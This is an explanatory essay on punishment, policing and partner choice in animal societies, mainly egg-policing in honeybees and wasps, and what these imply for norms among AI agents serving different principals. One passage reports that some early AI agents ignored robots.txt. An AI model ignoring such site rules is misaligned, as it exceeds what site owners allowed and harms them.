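# Punishment, reputation and policing in animal societies, and what they imply for norms among AI agents

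## What enforcement is, and what it means to test AI norms against animals

In biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits others but that an individual could gain by withholding. Genes in a genome cooperate, as do bees in a hive and fish of different species on a reef. Any of them can cheat by taking the benefits of cooperation while withholding their own contribution or harming their partner. Many animals have ways of limiting cheating, which biologists call enforcement. Honeybee workers eat one another's eggs, high-ranking monkeys break up fights, and reef fish chase or abandon the small cleaner fish that bite them. Enforcement now interests people outside biology because AI agents (AI systems that take actions towards a goal over several steps) have begun to act online for different people and companies, and nobody has settled what would hold them to shared standards of conduct.

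### The public goods problem

Economists study the trouble with cooperation in an experiment called the public goods game. In the version that Pfattheicher and Keller (2014) used in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, whatever each of them put in. A player who contributes c tokens, in a group whose contributions add up to T, therefore ends the round with 20 − c + 0.4T. If every player either contributes everything or keeps everything, the outcomes are these:

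| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

*Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, which reports an experiment with the same numbers, explains that a player who contributes 20 tokens gets only 8 back. Keeping the tokens is therefore worth 12 more than contributing them, whatever the others do. If all four players keep their tokens, each ends with 20, when each could have had 32 if all had contributed. If the tokens stand for offspring, the same arithmetic applies to animals that calculate nothing. In a population of contributors, a free-riding type leaves more young and spreads, and the average number of offspring falls towards 20.

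### Hamilton's rule and where it stops

Kinship is part of the solution. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that natural selection favours a cooperative act if rB > C, a rule that Allen (2025) explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*. B is the benefit to the recipient and C the cost to the actor, both counted in offspring, and r is the relatedness between the two. A gene for helping can spread through relatives who carry copies of it, so a relative's gain, multiplied by r, counts towards the helper's own success. In the public goods game, a full contribution costs the contributor 12 tokens and brings the other three players 8 each, a total of 24. Hamilton's rule then favours contributing if 24r > 12, that is, if r exceeds one half. Clones would therefore contribute, cousins would not, and full siblings, with a relatedness of exactly one half, would not be favoured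 either way.

Relatedness needs a baseline, since any two members of a species share most of their genes. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the usual correction: r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), where Q is the probability that actor and recipient carry identical copies of the gene in question and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. Two strangers score zero, and 0 × 24 is less than 12. Partners of different species, such as an insect and the plant it pollinates, have no kinship. In *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) therefore treat kin selection as unable to favour cooperation between unrelated partners.

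Theorists still argue over how much the rule explains. Allen notes that real cooperation often involves several individuals whose contributions combine in complicated ways, so a single B and C may not describe it. Matthijs van Veelen published a generalised version in 2025 with extra terms for such effects. *The inclusive fitness controversy* describes an abstract form of the rule that holds for every case of natural selection, including those where r is zero. But when r is zero, the rule requires C to be negative, which means that helping must benefit the helper. The rule is then true but leaves open where that benefit comes from. Ratnieks and Wenseleers argue in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that even within insect families, relatedness is too low to explain how rarely workers breed.

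### What an enforcer can change

Enforcement can supply the missing payment, or take away the profit from cheating. Ågren and colleagues count an action as enforcement if it evolved at least partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners. Selfish behaviour, for them, raises the fitness of the individual that shows it and lowers the fitness of others. They then write down how much selfishness one individual experiences from its n partners:

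y(a) = β₁(a)z₁(a) + β₂(a)z₂(a) + … + βₙ(a)zₙ(a)

Here z is how selfishly a partner behaves, β is how strongly the individual interacts with that partner, and a is the individual's investment in enforcement. If y falls as a rises, the individual is enforcing cooperation. An enforcer can lower y in two ways. It can change the βs by shifting its interactions from one partner to another, which is partner choice, or it can change the zs by altering how partners behave, which Ågren and colleagues call partner manipulation.

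An animal that divides its time equally between a quite selfish partner (z = 0.8) and a fairly cooperative one (z = 0.2) experiences an average selfishness of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If it instead spends nine tenths of its time with the cooperative partner, the average falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. If it keeps dividing its time equally but reduces the selfish partner's z from 0.8 to 0.3, the average falls to 0.25. The enforcer does about equally well either way, but the rest of the population does not, because a partner that is only avoided remains as selfish as before and may exploit others. If both partners were at 0.8, every division of time would give 0.8, so choice requires a better partner to go to or the option of doing without one. Manipulation requires some power to change the current partner's behaviour.

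Enforcement also burdens whoever does it, and somebody has to gain enough to take on that burden. Ågren and colleagues review a 1995 model of mutual policing by Steven Frank in which unchecked selfishness settles at 1 − R, where R is the average relatedness in the group. Full policing evolves if the individual loses less than 1 − R by policing. In a group with an R of 0.25, selfishness settles at 0.75, and policing evolves even if the individual loses a fair amount by it. With an R of 0.9, selfishness settles at 0.1, so there is little to suppress. Ågren and colleagues adapted the model to replicating molecules in an early cell, then removed the benefit that policing brings to the cell as a whole. Policing could then spread only if R > 1, which is impossible. In this model, at least, individuals police only when they have a shared interest in the group's success.

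One part of the definition does not carry over to AI. Ågren and colleagues count an action as enforcement only if it evolved because it limits selfishness. They call actions that have the same effect but evolved for other reasons "by-product enforcement", and think egg-eating by worker insects may be an example. AI agents have no such evolutionary history, so for them enforcement has to mean any action that reduces the selfish behaviour that the enforcer or its relatives experience, whatever the action's origin.

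### Punishment, policing, partner choice and reputation

Punishment acts on z after a delay. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, adopt a three-part definition by the zoologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker. One individual cheats, the victim accepts a temporary loss to inflict a loss on the cheat, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the punisher, who gains overall. Biologists call it third-party punishment when an individual other than the victim punishes the cheat. In the punishment stage of Pfattheicher and Keller's version of the public goods game, each token a player spent took three from the target. A lone free-rider gains 12 tokens, so the other three players must spend four between them to cancel the gain. Each of the three does best by leaving the spending to the other two, so players can free-ride on punishment as well.

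Policing stops or undoes a selfish act, whether or not the offender behaves better afterwards. Ratnieks and Wenseleers distinguish it from punishment on the grounds that policing need not deter. For example, a bee whose egg another worker has eaten may lay again. In the models of Ågren and colleagues, if a group polices a share A of its interactions, its members experience only (1 − A) times the average selfishness. Policing three quarters of all interactions therefore reduces an average selfishness of 0.8 to an experienced level of 0.2.

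"Policing" has several meanings in biology. Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, list three: impartial intervention in other animals' fights, which is what primatologists mean by it; the killing of workers' eggs in insect colonies; and, in evolutionary theory, any general repression of competition within a group. *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems* adds that theorists often assume policing has the same advantages and disadvantages as punishment, and that this assumption fits real interventions in fights poorly. A result about monkeys that separate fighters is therefore no evidence about bees that eat eggs.

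Partner choice acts on β and requires no response from the cheat. For example, a bumblebee that finds too little nectar may leave the plant and not come back. Legumes preferentially feed the root nodules whose bacteria supply nitrogen, which Ågren and colleagues also count as partner choice.

Reputation is information about an individual's past conduct that reaches others who were not its partner at the time. Because it is information rather than an action, it has no term of its own in the sum and matters only through what others do with it. A bystander that has seen another individual cheat can keep its own β low from the start, and a partner that is being watched has a reason to lower its z. Ågren and colleagues classify indirect reciprocity, in which individuals help those with a good record, as manipulation, because it draws cooperation from others who follow the same rule.

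The formula doesn't require the enforced conduct to be good for anyone outside the alliance, or even for those inside it. Raihani and Bshary point to theoretical work according to which punishment can stabilise any behaviour. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested this with human players in a version of the game where contributing was wasteful, and found that punishment sustained the wasteful norm too.

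### Agents, principals and norms

An AI agent today is usually a language model that can use tools such as a web browser. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) expect that such agents will soon search, negotiate and buy for their principals across much of online life.

Many groups of agents have no cheating problem in the biological sense. If one company sets a planner, a programmer and a reviewer to work on the same software, they may coordinate badly, but none of them has an interest of its own to serve by holding back. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, deny for this reason that such a team is a society. The public goods problem returns once agents answer to different principals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent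 Risks from Advanced AI*, stress that faithful agents do not solve it, because two agents that each do exactly what their principals want will still conflict if the principals want incompatible things. The agents may also have no common superior to settle the conflict. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed coordination protocol, observes that the common protocols for AI agents assume one principal behind every participant, whereas two agents from different principals have no authority over each other. This puts them in much the same position as two unrelated animals.

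A norm is a shared standard of conduct whose breach tends to bring a negative response. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), the expectation of that response separates norms from mere conventions. On the web, for example, site owners have for years used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone, and Pattison and colleagues report that most visitors complied voluntarily. When some early AI agents ignored the file, site owners responded with technical blocks, stricter terms of service and lawsuits. In the formula, a block sets β to zero. The enforcers were companies, though, and it is much less clear how agents could enforce norms among themselves. Lee and colleagues hold that no existing population of agents combines individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and large scale, so most of the evidence comes from experiments and simulations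 that have only some of these features.

### How to compare animals with AI agents

Watching animals cooperate reveals little about why they do it, because where enforcement works well, few individuals cheat and an observer sees hardly any enforcement. Ågren and colleagues say the best evidence comes from experiments that make individuals stop cooperating. In superb fairy-wrens, an Australian bird, a breeding pair and its helpers raise the young together. When researchers prevented helpers from helping, the breeding males punished them. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* describes a similar experiment on mice that nurse their litters together. Females did not punish a partner who had been absent and so unable to nurse, which suggests that punishment matters in only one of these two cooperative species.

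Differences between species can stand in for an experiment. Fig trees can drop fruits in which a wasp has laid eggs without pollinating, which kills the wasp's young. The fig species that do this most readily have wasps that pollinate more often. This suggests that the loss has to fall on the offspring of the wasp that cheated, since a tree that dropped fruits at random would not favor wasps that carry pollen. The corresponding question for AI agents is whether the loss falls on the agent that broke the norm, or at least on its principal, or on neither. The method throughout is to take a study in which enforcement was absent or varied in strength, work out which condition made the difference, and look for that condition among AI agents.

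Such an analogy can show what a known mechanism requires. If AI agents lack the requirement, there is good reason to doubt that the mechanism will work among them, unless their designers supply what is missing or find a substitute. The analogy cannot show that agents which meet the requirement will behave as animals do. The public goods game is a useful warning, because its rules transfer to AI agents unchanged but the behaviour does not. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives language models the same four-player game, with 20 tokens, a multiplier of 1.6 and three-for-one punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raises people's contributions in the final round by roughly twelve tokens, but slightly lowered those of the language-model agents. The agents had the means to punish, but the improvement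 in behaviour that forms the third part of Clutton-Brock and Parker's definition did not follow. No study of animals could have predicted that result, but the definition identifies which part of the mechanism was missing.

The animal record has a bias of its own, since the species that biologists can study are those whose cooperation lasted.

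## How destroying eggs and controlling food keep insect workers working

Fewer than one in a thousand honeybee workers lays eggs while the colony has a queen, although workers have functional ovaries. Biologists have calculated that more than half would lay if their nestmates did not interfere. Policing explains at least part of the gap. Here, policing refers to destroying eggs that workers have laid and to rationing food so that most female larvae cannot grow into queens.

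### What a worker gains by laying

In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. Workers of most species cannot mate, but they can have sons by laying unfertilised eggs. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to her brother, the queen's son, so she passes on more of her genes if the colony raises her son instead of a brother.

Workers that lay eggs do little else, so laying reduces the colony's output. In *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004) cite a study of prairie yellowjackets, a kind of wasp, in nests that had lost their queen. Observers never saw the laying workers forage, and when active, these workers were mostly laying or harassing others. In three wasp species, queenless colonies with laying workers produced between 50% and 75% as much as colonies of the same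 size with a queen. If every worker laid, nobody would gather food and the colony would die.

Somewhere between none and all, there is a share of laying workers at which one more worker does equally well by laying or by working. Suppose that e workers lay and w workers do the work. Ratnieks and Wenseleers apply Hamilton's rule to a worker who switches from working to laying. She gains if

(1/e)(rs − rm) > (1/w)(rf + rm)

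The left side is her benefit. She takes over about a 1/e share of the colony's male production, and within that share her sons (relatedness rs) replace the colony's average males (relatedness rm). The right side is her cost. The colony becomes 1/w less productive, so it raises fewer young queens, who are her sisters (relatedness rf), and fewer males. While few workers lay, 1/e is large and selection favours more laying. As e grows and w shrinks, the benefit falls and the cost rises until the two sides are equal, which happens when w(rs − rm) = e(rf + rm). The share of workers that lay is then

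e/(e + w) = (rs − rm)/(rs + rf)

In a large colony this becomes simpler. Thousands of unpoliced workers can lay far more male eggs than one queen, so nearly all males are workers' sons. To any one worker, the average male is then a nephew. The coefficients in the formula also weight relatedness by how much each sex contributes to later generations. When queens produce all the males, a male counts half as much as a female, which is why a worker's relatedness to her son was 0.5 above. When workers produce the males, the sexes count equally, and her relatedness to a son, who has no father and carries only her genes, becomes 1. Her relatedness to a nephew becomes the same as her relatedness to a sister, r. With rs = 1 and rm = rf = r, the share of laying workers is

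(1 − r)/(1 + r)

If the queen has mated with one male, the relatedness between workers (r) is 0.75 and 14% of workers should lay eggs. With two males, r is 0.5 and 33% should lay. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which lowers r to 0.3 and raises the share to 54%.

A honeybee colony of 1,000 workers, much smaller than a real one, illustrates the balance between what a worker gains and loses by laying eggs. If 100 workers already lay, another worker that starts laying gains 0.7/100 = 0.007 and loses 0.6/900 = 0.0007, so her gain is about ten times her loss. If 700 already lay, she gains 0.001 and loses 0.002. The gain and loss are equal when about 538 workers lay.

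The formula assumes that a colony's output falls in proportion to the share of workers that lay. Wenseleers and colleagues also allow for steeper losses by making output proportional to (1 − z)^k, where z is the share that lays. For large colonies, the predicted share is then (1 − r)/(1 + (2k − 1)r). Even with k = 5, so that the first 1% of workers to lay would reduce the colony's output by about 5%, 19% of honeybee workers should lay. The observed share is between 0.01% and 0.1%. No plausible loss of output explains so large a difference, so something else must remove the advantage of laying.

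### What happens to the eggs

In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs. They chose honeybees because the queen mates with so many males that workers are more closely related to her sons than to other workers' sons, which gives them a reason to interfere. They placed male eggs laid by workers and by queens in colonies and counted how many were left a day later. Over 24 trials in 20 colonies, 0.7% of the worker-laid eggs survived (9 of 1,340), compared with 45% of the queen-laid eggs (661 of 1,461).

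Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), who tabulate these counts in the supplement to *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, define the effectiveness of policing as one minus the ratio of the two survival rates, which here is 1 − 0.0067/0.4524, or 98.5%. The ratio corrects for eggs that disappear for other reasons, as more than half of the queen-laid eggs did. Queen-laid eggs usually survive better than this. In another honeybee test in the same table, 80% survived for three days, and policing was nearly as effective, at 97.7%.

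These tests used eggs that researchers had given to the bees. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, estimated how often workers lay eggs naturally. In the four colonies studied, the queen had an uncommon variant of an enzyme, and most of the workers also carried a different variant. A freshly laid egg contains only its mother's form of the enzyme, so Visscher could trace some eggs to workers with certainty. Workers had definitely laid 8 of the 413 eggs that were up to two hours old, but only 4 of the 1,549 that were up to 16 hours old.

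Visscher also planted 92 worker-laid eggs and counted them every 15 minutes. Workers removed about 2.6% of the remaining eggs each minute, so half were gone in less than half an hour. From these rates, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, though the data are consistent with anything from 4% to 14%. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Very few workers lay eggs. If 0.01% do, a colony of 35,000 has three or four laying workers. Visscher calls the situation a stalemate because a few workers keep laying eggs and the others keep removing them.

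Egg-eating thus explains why workers have so few sons. It does not yet explain why so few workers try.

### Ten species compared

If policing discourages laying, workers should lay less in species where policing is more effective. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in the honeybee and nine species of wasp, the only species for which they had all the necessary data. They counted a worker as laying if dissection showed an egg in her ovaries at least half the size of a mature one. They measured the effectiveness of policing by comparing the survival of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs, or by comparing the proportion of workers' sons among male eggs with the proportion among older males. Workers, the queen or both do the policing, depending on the species.

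| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, with queen | Workers laying, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
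| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |

In colonies with a queen, the correlation between policing and laying was −0.94, close to the strongest possible. Related species may resemble each other because they share ancestors, so Wenseleers and Ratnieks repeated the analysis on differences between branches of the family tree, and the result held.

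In colonies with a queen, workers laid more when they were more closely related (a correlation of 0.82), the opposite of what Hamilton's rule alone would suggest. Policing could explain this, since less related workers have more reason to police one another. In queenless colonies, where policing normally stops, fewer workers laid when they were more closely related (−0.79). Kinship therefore does restrain workers, but differences in policing mask its effect in colonies with a queen.

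Queenless colonies also show that workers in well-policed species are able to lay. The share of honeybee workers laying rose from 0.07% with a queen to a peak of 36.4%, 31 days after researchers removed her. In all four species with policing at 98% or above, the share of layers at least quadrupled without a queen. In the other six it roughly doubled at most, and in the Norwegian wasp and the paper wasp it did not rise.

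Losing the queen does more to a colony than remove policing. A queenless colony raises no new queens, so a worker who stops working reduces only its production of males. The term rf then drops out of the formula, and the predicted share becomes 1 − r. Wenseleers and colleagues derived this in 2004, and for honeybees it gives 70%, about twice the observed figure of roughly 40%. Ratnieks and Wenseleers compare the observed figure with a prediction of 54%, which comes close to treating a queenless colony as the same colony without policing. The queen's chemical signals also disappear, and these may affect the workers' ovaries directly.

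*Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)* describes a colony whose workers kept policing even though they had no queen and no prospect of raising one. In this colony, 12.6% of the workers had active ovaries. They laid many eggs, all of which the colony destroyed. A second queenless colony, founded eight weeks later with bees from the same mother colony, did the same. Since these workers laid eggs despite continued policing, losing the queen must have been enough to make them start. However, the evidence comes from a single family of bees.

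Correlation across ten species cannot establish that policing caused the restraint. The restraint could instead make policing more effective, because workers may find it easier to remove nearly every egg when there are few. Visscher notes that workers removed eggs more slowly in the 1989 trials, where more eggs arrived at once. A third factor could also produce both effects. Oi, Brown and colleagues (2020) report in *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* that the common wasp queen's fertility signals suppress the workers' reproduction and also mark her eggs, which lets workers tell them apart from other workers' eggs. Species with strong queen signals might therefore have both fewer laying workers and better policing, even if policing did not discourage workers from laying.

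The sample is also narrow, with nine of the ten species belonging to one family. From the red wasp to the Norwegian wasp, policing rises from 72% to 94%, but the share of laying workers does not decline steadily. The low shares all come from species with policing at 98% or more.

Wenseleers and colleagues had predicted both results two years earlier: less laying where policing is more effective and, among queenless colonies, less laying where relatedness is higher. That makes the comparison more convincing than a pattern noticed only afterwards. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to disable policing in colonies that kept their queen and follow them for many generations.

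### Restraint without learning

The proposed mechanism is evolutionary, so it works over generations. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, call it acquiescence, meaning that selection favours individuals that conform to what the group enforces because resisting no longer benefits them. A gene that made a worker slightly more likely to activate her ovaries would spread where nobody policed, because she would gain sons. If others ate nearly all her eggs, she would gain almost nothing, while the colony would still lose her work and raise fewer of her relatives. The gene would then become rarer, and after many generations few workers would try to lay.

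Policing can work without any worker noticing that her eggs are disappearing. The unusual queenless colony fits this account, since its workers laid eggs although none survived. Punishment in cleaner fish works differently, because the punished fish changes its own behaviour. In some ponerine ants, workers also police the egg-layer directly by attacking her, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that her ovaries may shrink as a result.

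How effective must policing be before no worker should lay? In the 2004 model, laying stops paying when

S < (1 + 4r)q/n

S is the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid ones, n is the number of workers, and q is the number of laying workers needed to match the queen's output of male eggs. The threshold becomes stricter as the colony grows, because losing one worker matters less in a large workforce. For a European hornet colony of about 400 workers, with q at 2.5 and r at 0.67, workers should stop laying once S is below 2.3%, which means policing above 97.7%. For a honeybee colony of 35,000, with q at 25 and r at 0.3, policing must exceed 99.8%.

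The hornet fits the model fairly well. Its measured policing is 98.0%, just above the threshold, and 2.8% of workers lay eggs, whereas the model predicts none. The honeybee fits badly. At its measured policing of 98.4%, the model's full equation predicts that about half of the workers should still lay, because the colony is so large. If all 35,000 workers laid and only 1.6% of their eggs survived, they would still produce as many males as 560 unpoliced workers, while the queen produces only as many as 25 unpoliced workers would. *When Resistance Is Useless* attributes the honeybee workers' restraint to policing, but under the model the measured level of policing is too low to produce that restraint alone.

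Several things could explain the difference. Policing in an ordinary colony may be more thorough than the tests suggest. Honeybee workers also attack nestmates with developed ovaries, which the model leaves out, and nobody knew in 2004 how much this reduced laying. The queen's signals may also play a role, but this is disputed. Wenseleers and colleagues argued that workers merely use these signals to tell whether the queen is present and then respond in their own interest, whereas Oi and colleagues describe direct suppression in the common wasp. There is good evidence that policing discourages laying across the group of species, but weaker evidence that it fully explains the most extreme case.

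### Deciding who becomes a queen

A second conflict arises earlier in life. A female honeybee larva can become either a queen or a worker, and she usually has more to gain as a queen because she is more closely related to her own offspring than to her sisters' offspring. For species that found new colonies by swarming, Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that if each female could choose, a fraction (1 − rf)/(1 + rm) should become queens. When all males are the queen's sons, rm is 0.25, and the formula gives 20% if the queen has mated once and 56% for honeybees. In reality, about one female honeybee larva in 10,000 becomes a queen.

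Honeybee workers control which larvae become queens by controlling their food. They raise a few larvae on royal jelly in large cells, and give those in ordinary cells too little food to become full-sized queens. A larva in an ordinary cell could still develop into a small queen, but a small queen could hardly lay enough eggs to sustain a colony of more than 35,000 bees. The larval cells are also open, so workers could kill a larva that tried. Rationing prevents a selfish act and leaves the larva little reason to attempt it, whereas egg-eating undoes a selfish act after it has happened.

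In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, workers lack this control. They stock each cell with the same amount of food, whether for a future queen or a future worker, and then close it. Queens and workers are the same size, so a larva needs no extra food to become a queen. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, up to 20% of females become queens, though a colony needs only one or two new queens a year. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024) compiled data on 21 *Melipona* species and put the typical share at around 10%. Workers kill most of the surplus queens or chase them out soon after they emerge. *Stingless bee classification and biology (Hymenoptera, Apidae)* notes that colonies keep some as replacements, and that beekeepers have seen others enter nests that had lost their queen.

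Earlier models predicted that 14% to 20% of *Melipona* females would become queens, about twice what researchers found. Ferreira and colleagues traced the error to the assumed cost of excess queens to the colony. The older models assumed that colonies could keep producing new swarms until every female became a queen. But colonies must also replace workers that die, so in the revised model swarming stops once 45% of females become queens. With this higher cost, the model predicts an average of 10.0% for eight well-studied species, compared with an observed average of 8.4%. This match is closer than the egg-laying model's for honeybees, and it came from measuring the costs in more detail without changing the theory.

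Killing surplus queens does not discourage *Melipona* larvae from becoming queens, because all the queens come from the same kind of cell and the killing reduces their chances equally. If workers destroy nine queens in ten without regard to origin, each larva has the same prospects relative to her rivals as before, so the survival rate cancels out in the model. Killing can discourage cheating if it is selective. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, workers raise proper queens in larger cells and kill most of the undersized ones that develop in worker cells. According to calculations in *When Resistance Is Useless*, an undersized queen survives only 4.6% as often as a normal one, and 0.6% of the females in worker cells become queens.

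### What made policing effective

Policing worked where insects could reliably tell which eggs or queens to destroy. Honeybee workers can tell worker-laid eggs from queen-laid ones, but Ratnieks and Visscher found that they don't distinguish between the larvae. Eggs hatch after about three days, so a worker-laid egg that lasts that long is safe. Visscher's data also suggest that removal slows as eggs age, since 1% or 2% last three days and practically none would at the initial rate. Telling the eggs apart depends on a signal that is hard to fake. In the common wasp, the same hormone is linked to both a female's fertility and the chemical cues that reveal it, and Oi and colleagues consider whether this link keeps the cues reliable.

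Removing an egg was also easy and wasted little. An egg cannot resist, and the colony has put little into it, because most of the resources needed to raise a male go into feeding the larva. Mistakes do little harm for the same reason. A single honeybee worker can lay about ten eggs a day, and Wenseleers and colleagues estimate that five workers could supply all the male eggs a colony needs, so the queen can easily replace the few that workers destroy by mistake. By contrast, *Melipona* workers destroy surplus queens only after the colony has used resources to raise them into adults that do no work.

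Finally, policing had to remove almost all the gain from cheating. In the model, a large honeybee colony needs a policing rate above 99.8%, because each cheat bears so little of the damage that even a slight chance of success makes cheating worthwhile.

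## Why insect workers police one another, and how some escape

When a honeybee worker eats another worker's egg, she makes room for one of the queen's. Destroying workers' eggs, or policing, therefore benefits her if she is more closely related to the queen's sons than to the sons of other workers. In 1984 the biologist Christopher Starr pointed out that this depends on how many males the queen has mated with.

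### The arithmetic of relatedness

A worker's relatedness to her brothers, the queen's sons, is 0.25 however many mates the queen had, because males have no father. Her relatedness to a nephew, another worker's son, is half her relatedness to his mother. Two workers have a relatedness of 0.25 through the queen, plus 0.5 if they share a father. If k males each fathered an equal share of the workers, the chance of a shared father is 1/k. The average relatedness between workers is then 0.25 + 0.5/k, so a worker's average relatedness to a nephew is 0.125 + 0.25/k.

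| Fathers (k) | Relatedness to another worker's son | Relatedness to the queen's son | Gain from replacing the first with the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

On these grounds alone, workers should police when k exceeds 2. Fathers rarely have equal shares, so biologists use the effective paternity, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If two males father 80% and 20% of the workers, it is 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.47. This is below 2, so a worker is still more closely related to her nephews than to her brothers. The queen's relatedness is 0.5 to her sons and 0.25 to her daughters' sons, so she gains by eating workers' eggs however often she has mated.

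### Does relatedness predict who has sons?

*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) tested this arithmetic with genetic data on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, and found no significant effect of relatedness (p = 0.13). The arithmetic predicts that workers have many sons where queens mate once and few where queens mate often, but the trend ran in the opposite direction. In 43 of the species, workers are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those 43 they produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that the harm worker laying does to the colony matters more than relatedness. They suspected that biologists had found policing mostly in species whose queens mate often because those were the species they had mostly studied.

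Ratnieks and Wenseleers answer with a larger comparison of 90 species. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males in species whose workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% in the other species. In 48 species with evidence on policing itself, workers also policed more often where relatedness favoured it. Both results held after the researchers accounted for the species' common ancestry.

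Only seven of the earlier study's 50 species had workers more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Because related species do not count as independent evidence, the direct comparison of the two groups rested on three contrasts. The main regression used more of the data and had a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect, but it could have missed a moderate one. Despite their different conclusions, the results of both studies show that workers produce few of the males even where relatedness gives them no reason to police. Relatedness may explain why the workers' share is about 14% in those species and only 0.14% where workers are closer to the queen's sons, but something else must keep it as low as 14%.

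Wasps show the same pattern in miniature. These figures come from a table in Wenseleers, Badcock and colleagues (2005), *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp*:

| Species | Effective paternity | Males that are workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| Bald-faced hornet | 1.00 | 21% |
| Asian giant hornet | 1.03 | 0% |
| European hornet | 1.11 | 0% |
| Red wasp | 1.50 | 11% |
| Common wasp | 1.90 | 0% |
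| German wasp | 2.35 | 0.6% |
| Southern yellowjacket | 3.27 | 0% |
| Eastern yellowjacket | 7.14 | 0% |

Workers have almost no sons in species with an effective paternity above 2, but the number varies widely in species below that. European hornets are below 2, and their workers still eat one another's eggs, although this replaces nephews with less closely related brothers.

Comparing colonies within one species avoids confounding by ancestry. Some Saxon wasp queens mate once and others several times, so workers might police one another only when their queen has mated several times. In 2000 Kevin Foster and Francis Ratnieks reported this pattern in nine colonies. Workers' sons made up 48% of males where effective paternity was close to 1, but only 4% where it was close to 2. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues repeated the test on 11 Danish colonies with queens and found no such link (*Colony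 stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, 2011). In one fully built nest whose queen had mated with three males, workers' sons made up 40% of the males in large cells and 87% of those in small cells. In two less developed nests whose queens had mated once, the sample contained no workers' sons. The age of the nest and the type of cell explained the pattern better than relatedness did.

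Bonckaert and colleagues also found that workers' body chemicals did not vary more in colonies where their mother had more mates, so the workers probably could not tell how many mates she had. This is evidence against workers adjusting their policing to the number of mates in their own colony. Natural selection could still have adjusted policing to the number that is usual for the species.

### How much must the colony gain?

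Laying workers do little other work, so policing might pay by making the colony more productive. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, worked out how large the gain would have to be. They followed a gene for policing through a population in which each queen mates k times. Let P be the share of males that are the queen's sons and R the colony's output of young queens and males. For mutations that change policing slightly, more policing evolves if

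R′/P′ > (2 − k)R / [2(2 + k + kP)]

where R′ and P′ are the rates at which R and P change as policing increases. If k is 2, the right side is zero, and policing spreads if it raises output at all. If k is 1 and nearly all males are already the queen's, output must rise by 0.125% for each percentage point of males that passes from workers to the queen. If k is 10, policing can spread even if output falls by up to 0.18% per point.

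Olejarz and colleagues reject inclusive fitness, the kin-based accounting behind Hamilton's rule, as a tool for studying policing, but for small mutations it gives the same answer. If a colony whose queen mated once puts equal resources into young queens (relatedness 0.75) and males (0.25), the brood's average value to a worker is 0.5. Replacing nephews with brothers lowers her relatedness to each male by 0.125, which lowers the brood's average value by 0.0625, or one eighth.

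Olejarz and colleagues also consider mutations with large effects. In one example with k = 1, policing evolves if output rises by 0.1% when half the workers police and by 0.31% when all do. In another with k = 3, policing does not evolve if output falls by 0.1% when a third of the workers police and by 0.21% when half do. They conclude that the relatedness argument breaks down under small changes in efficiency.

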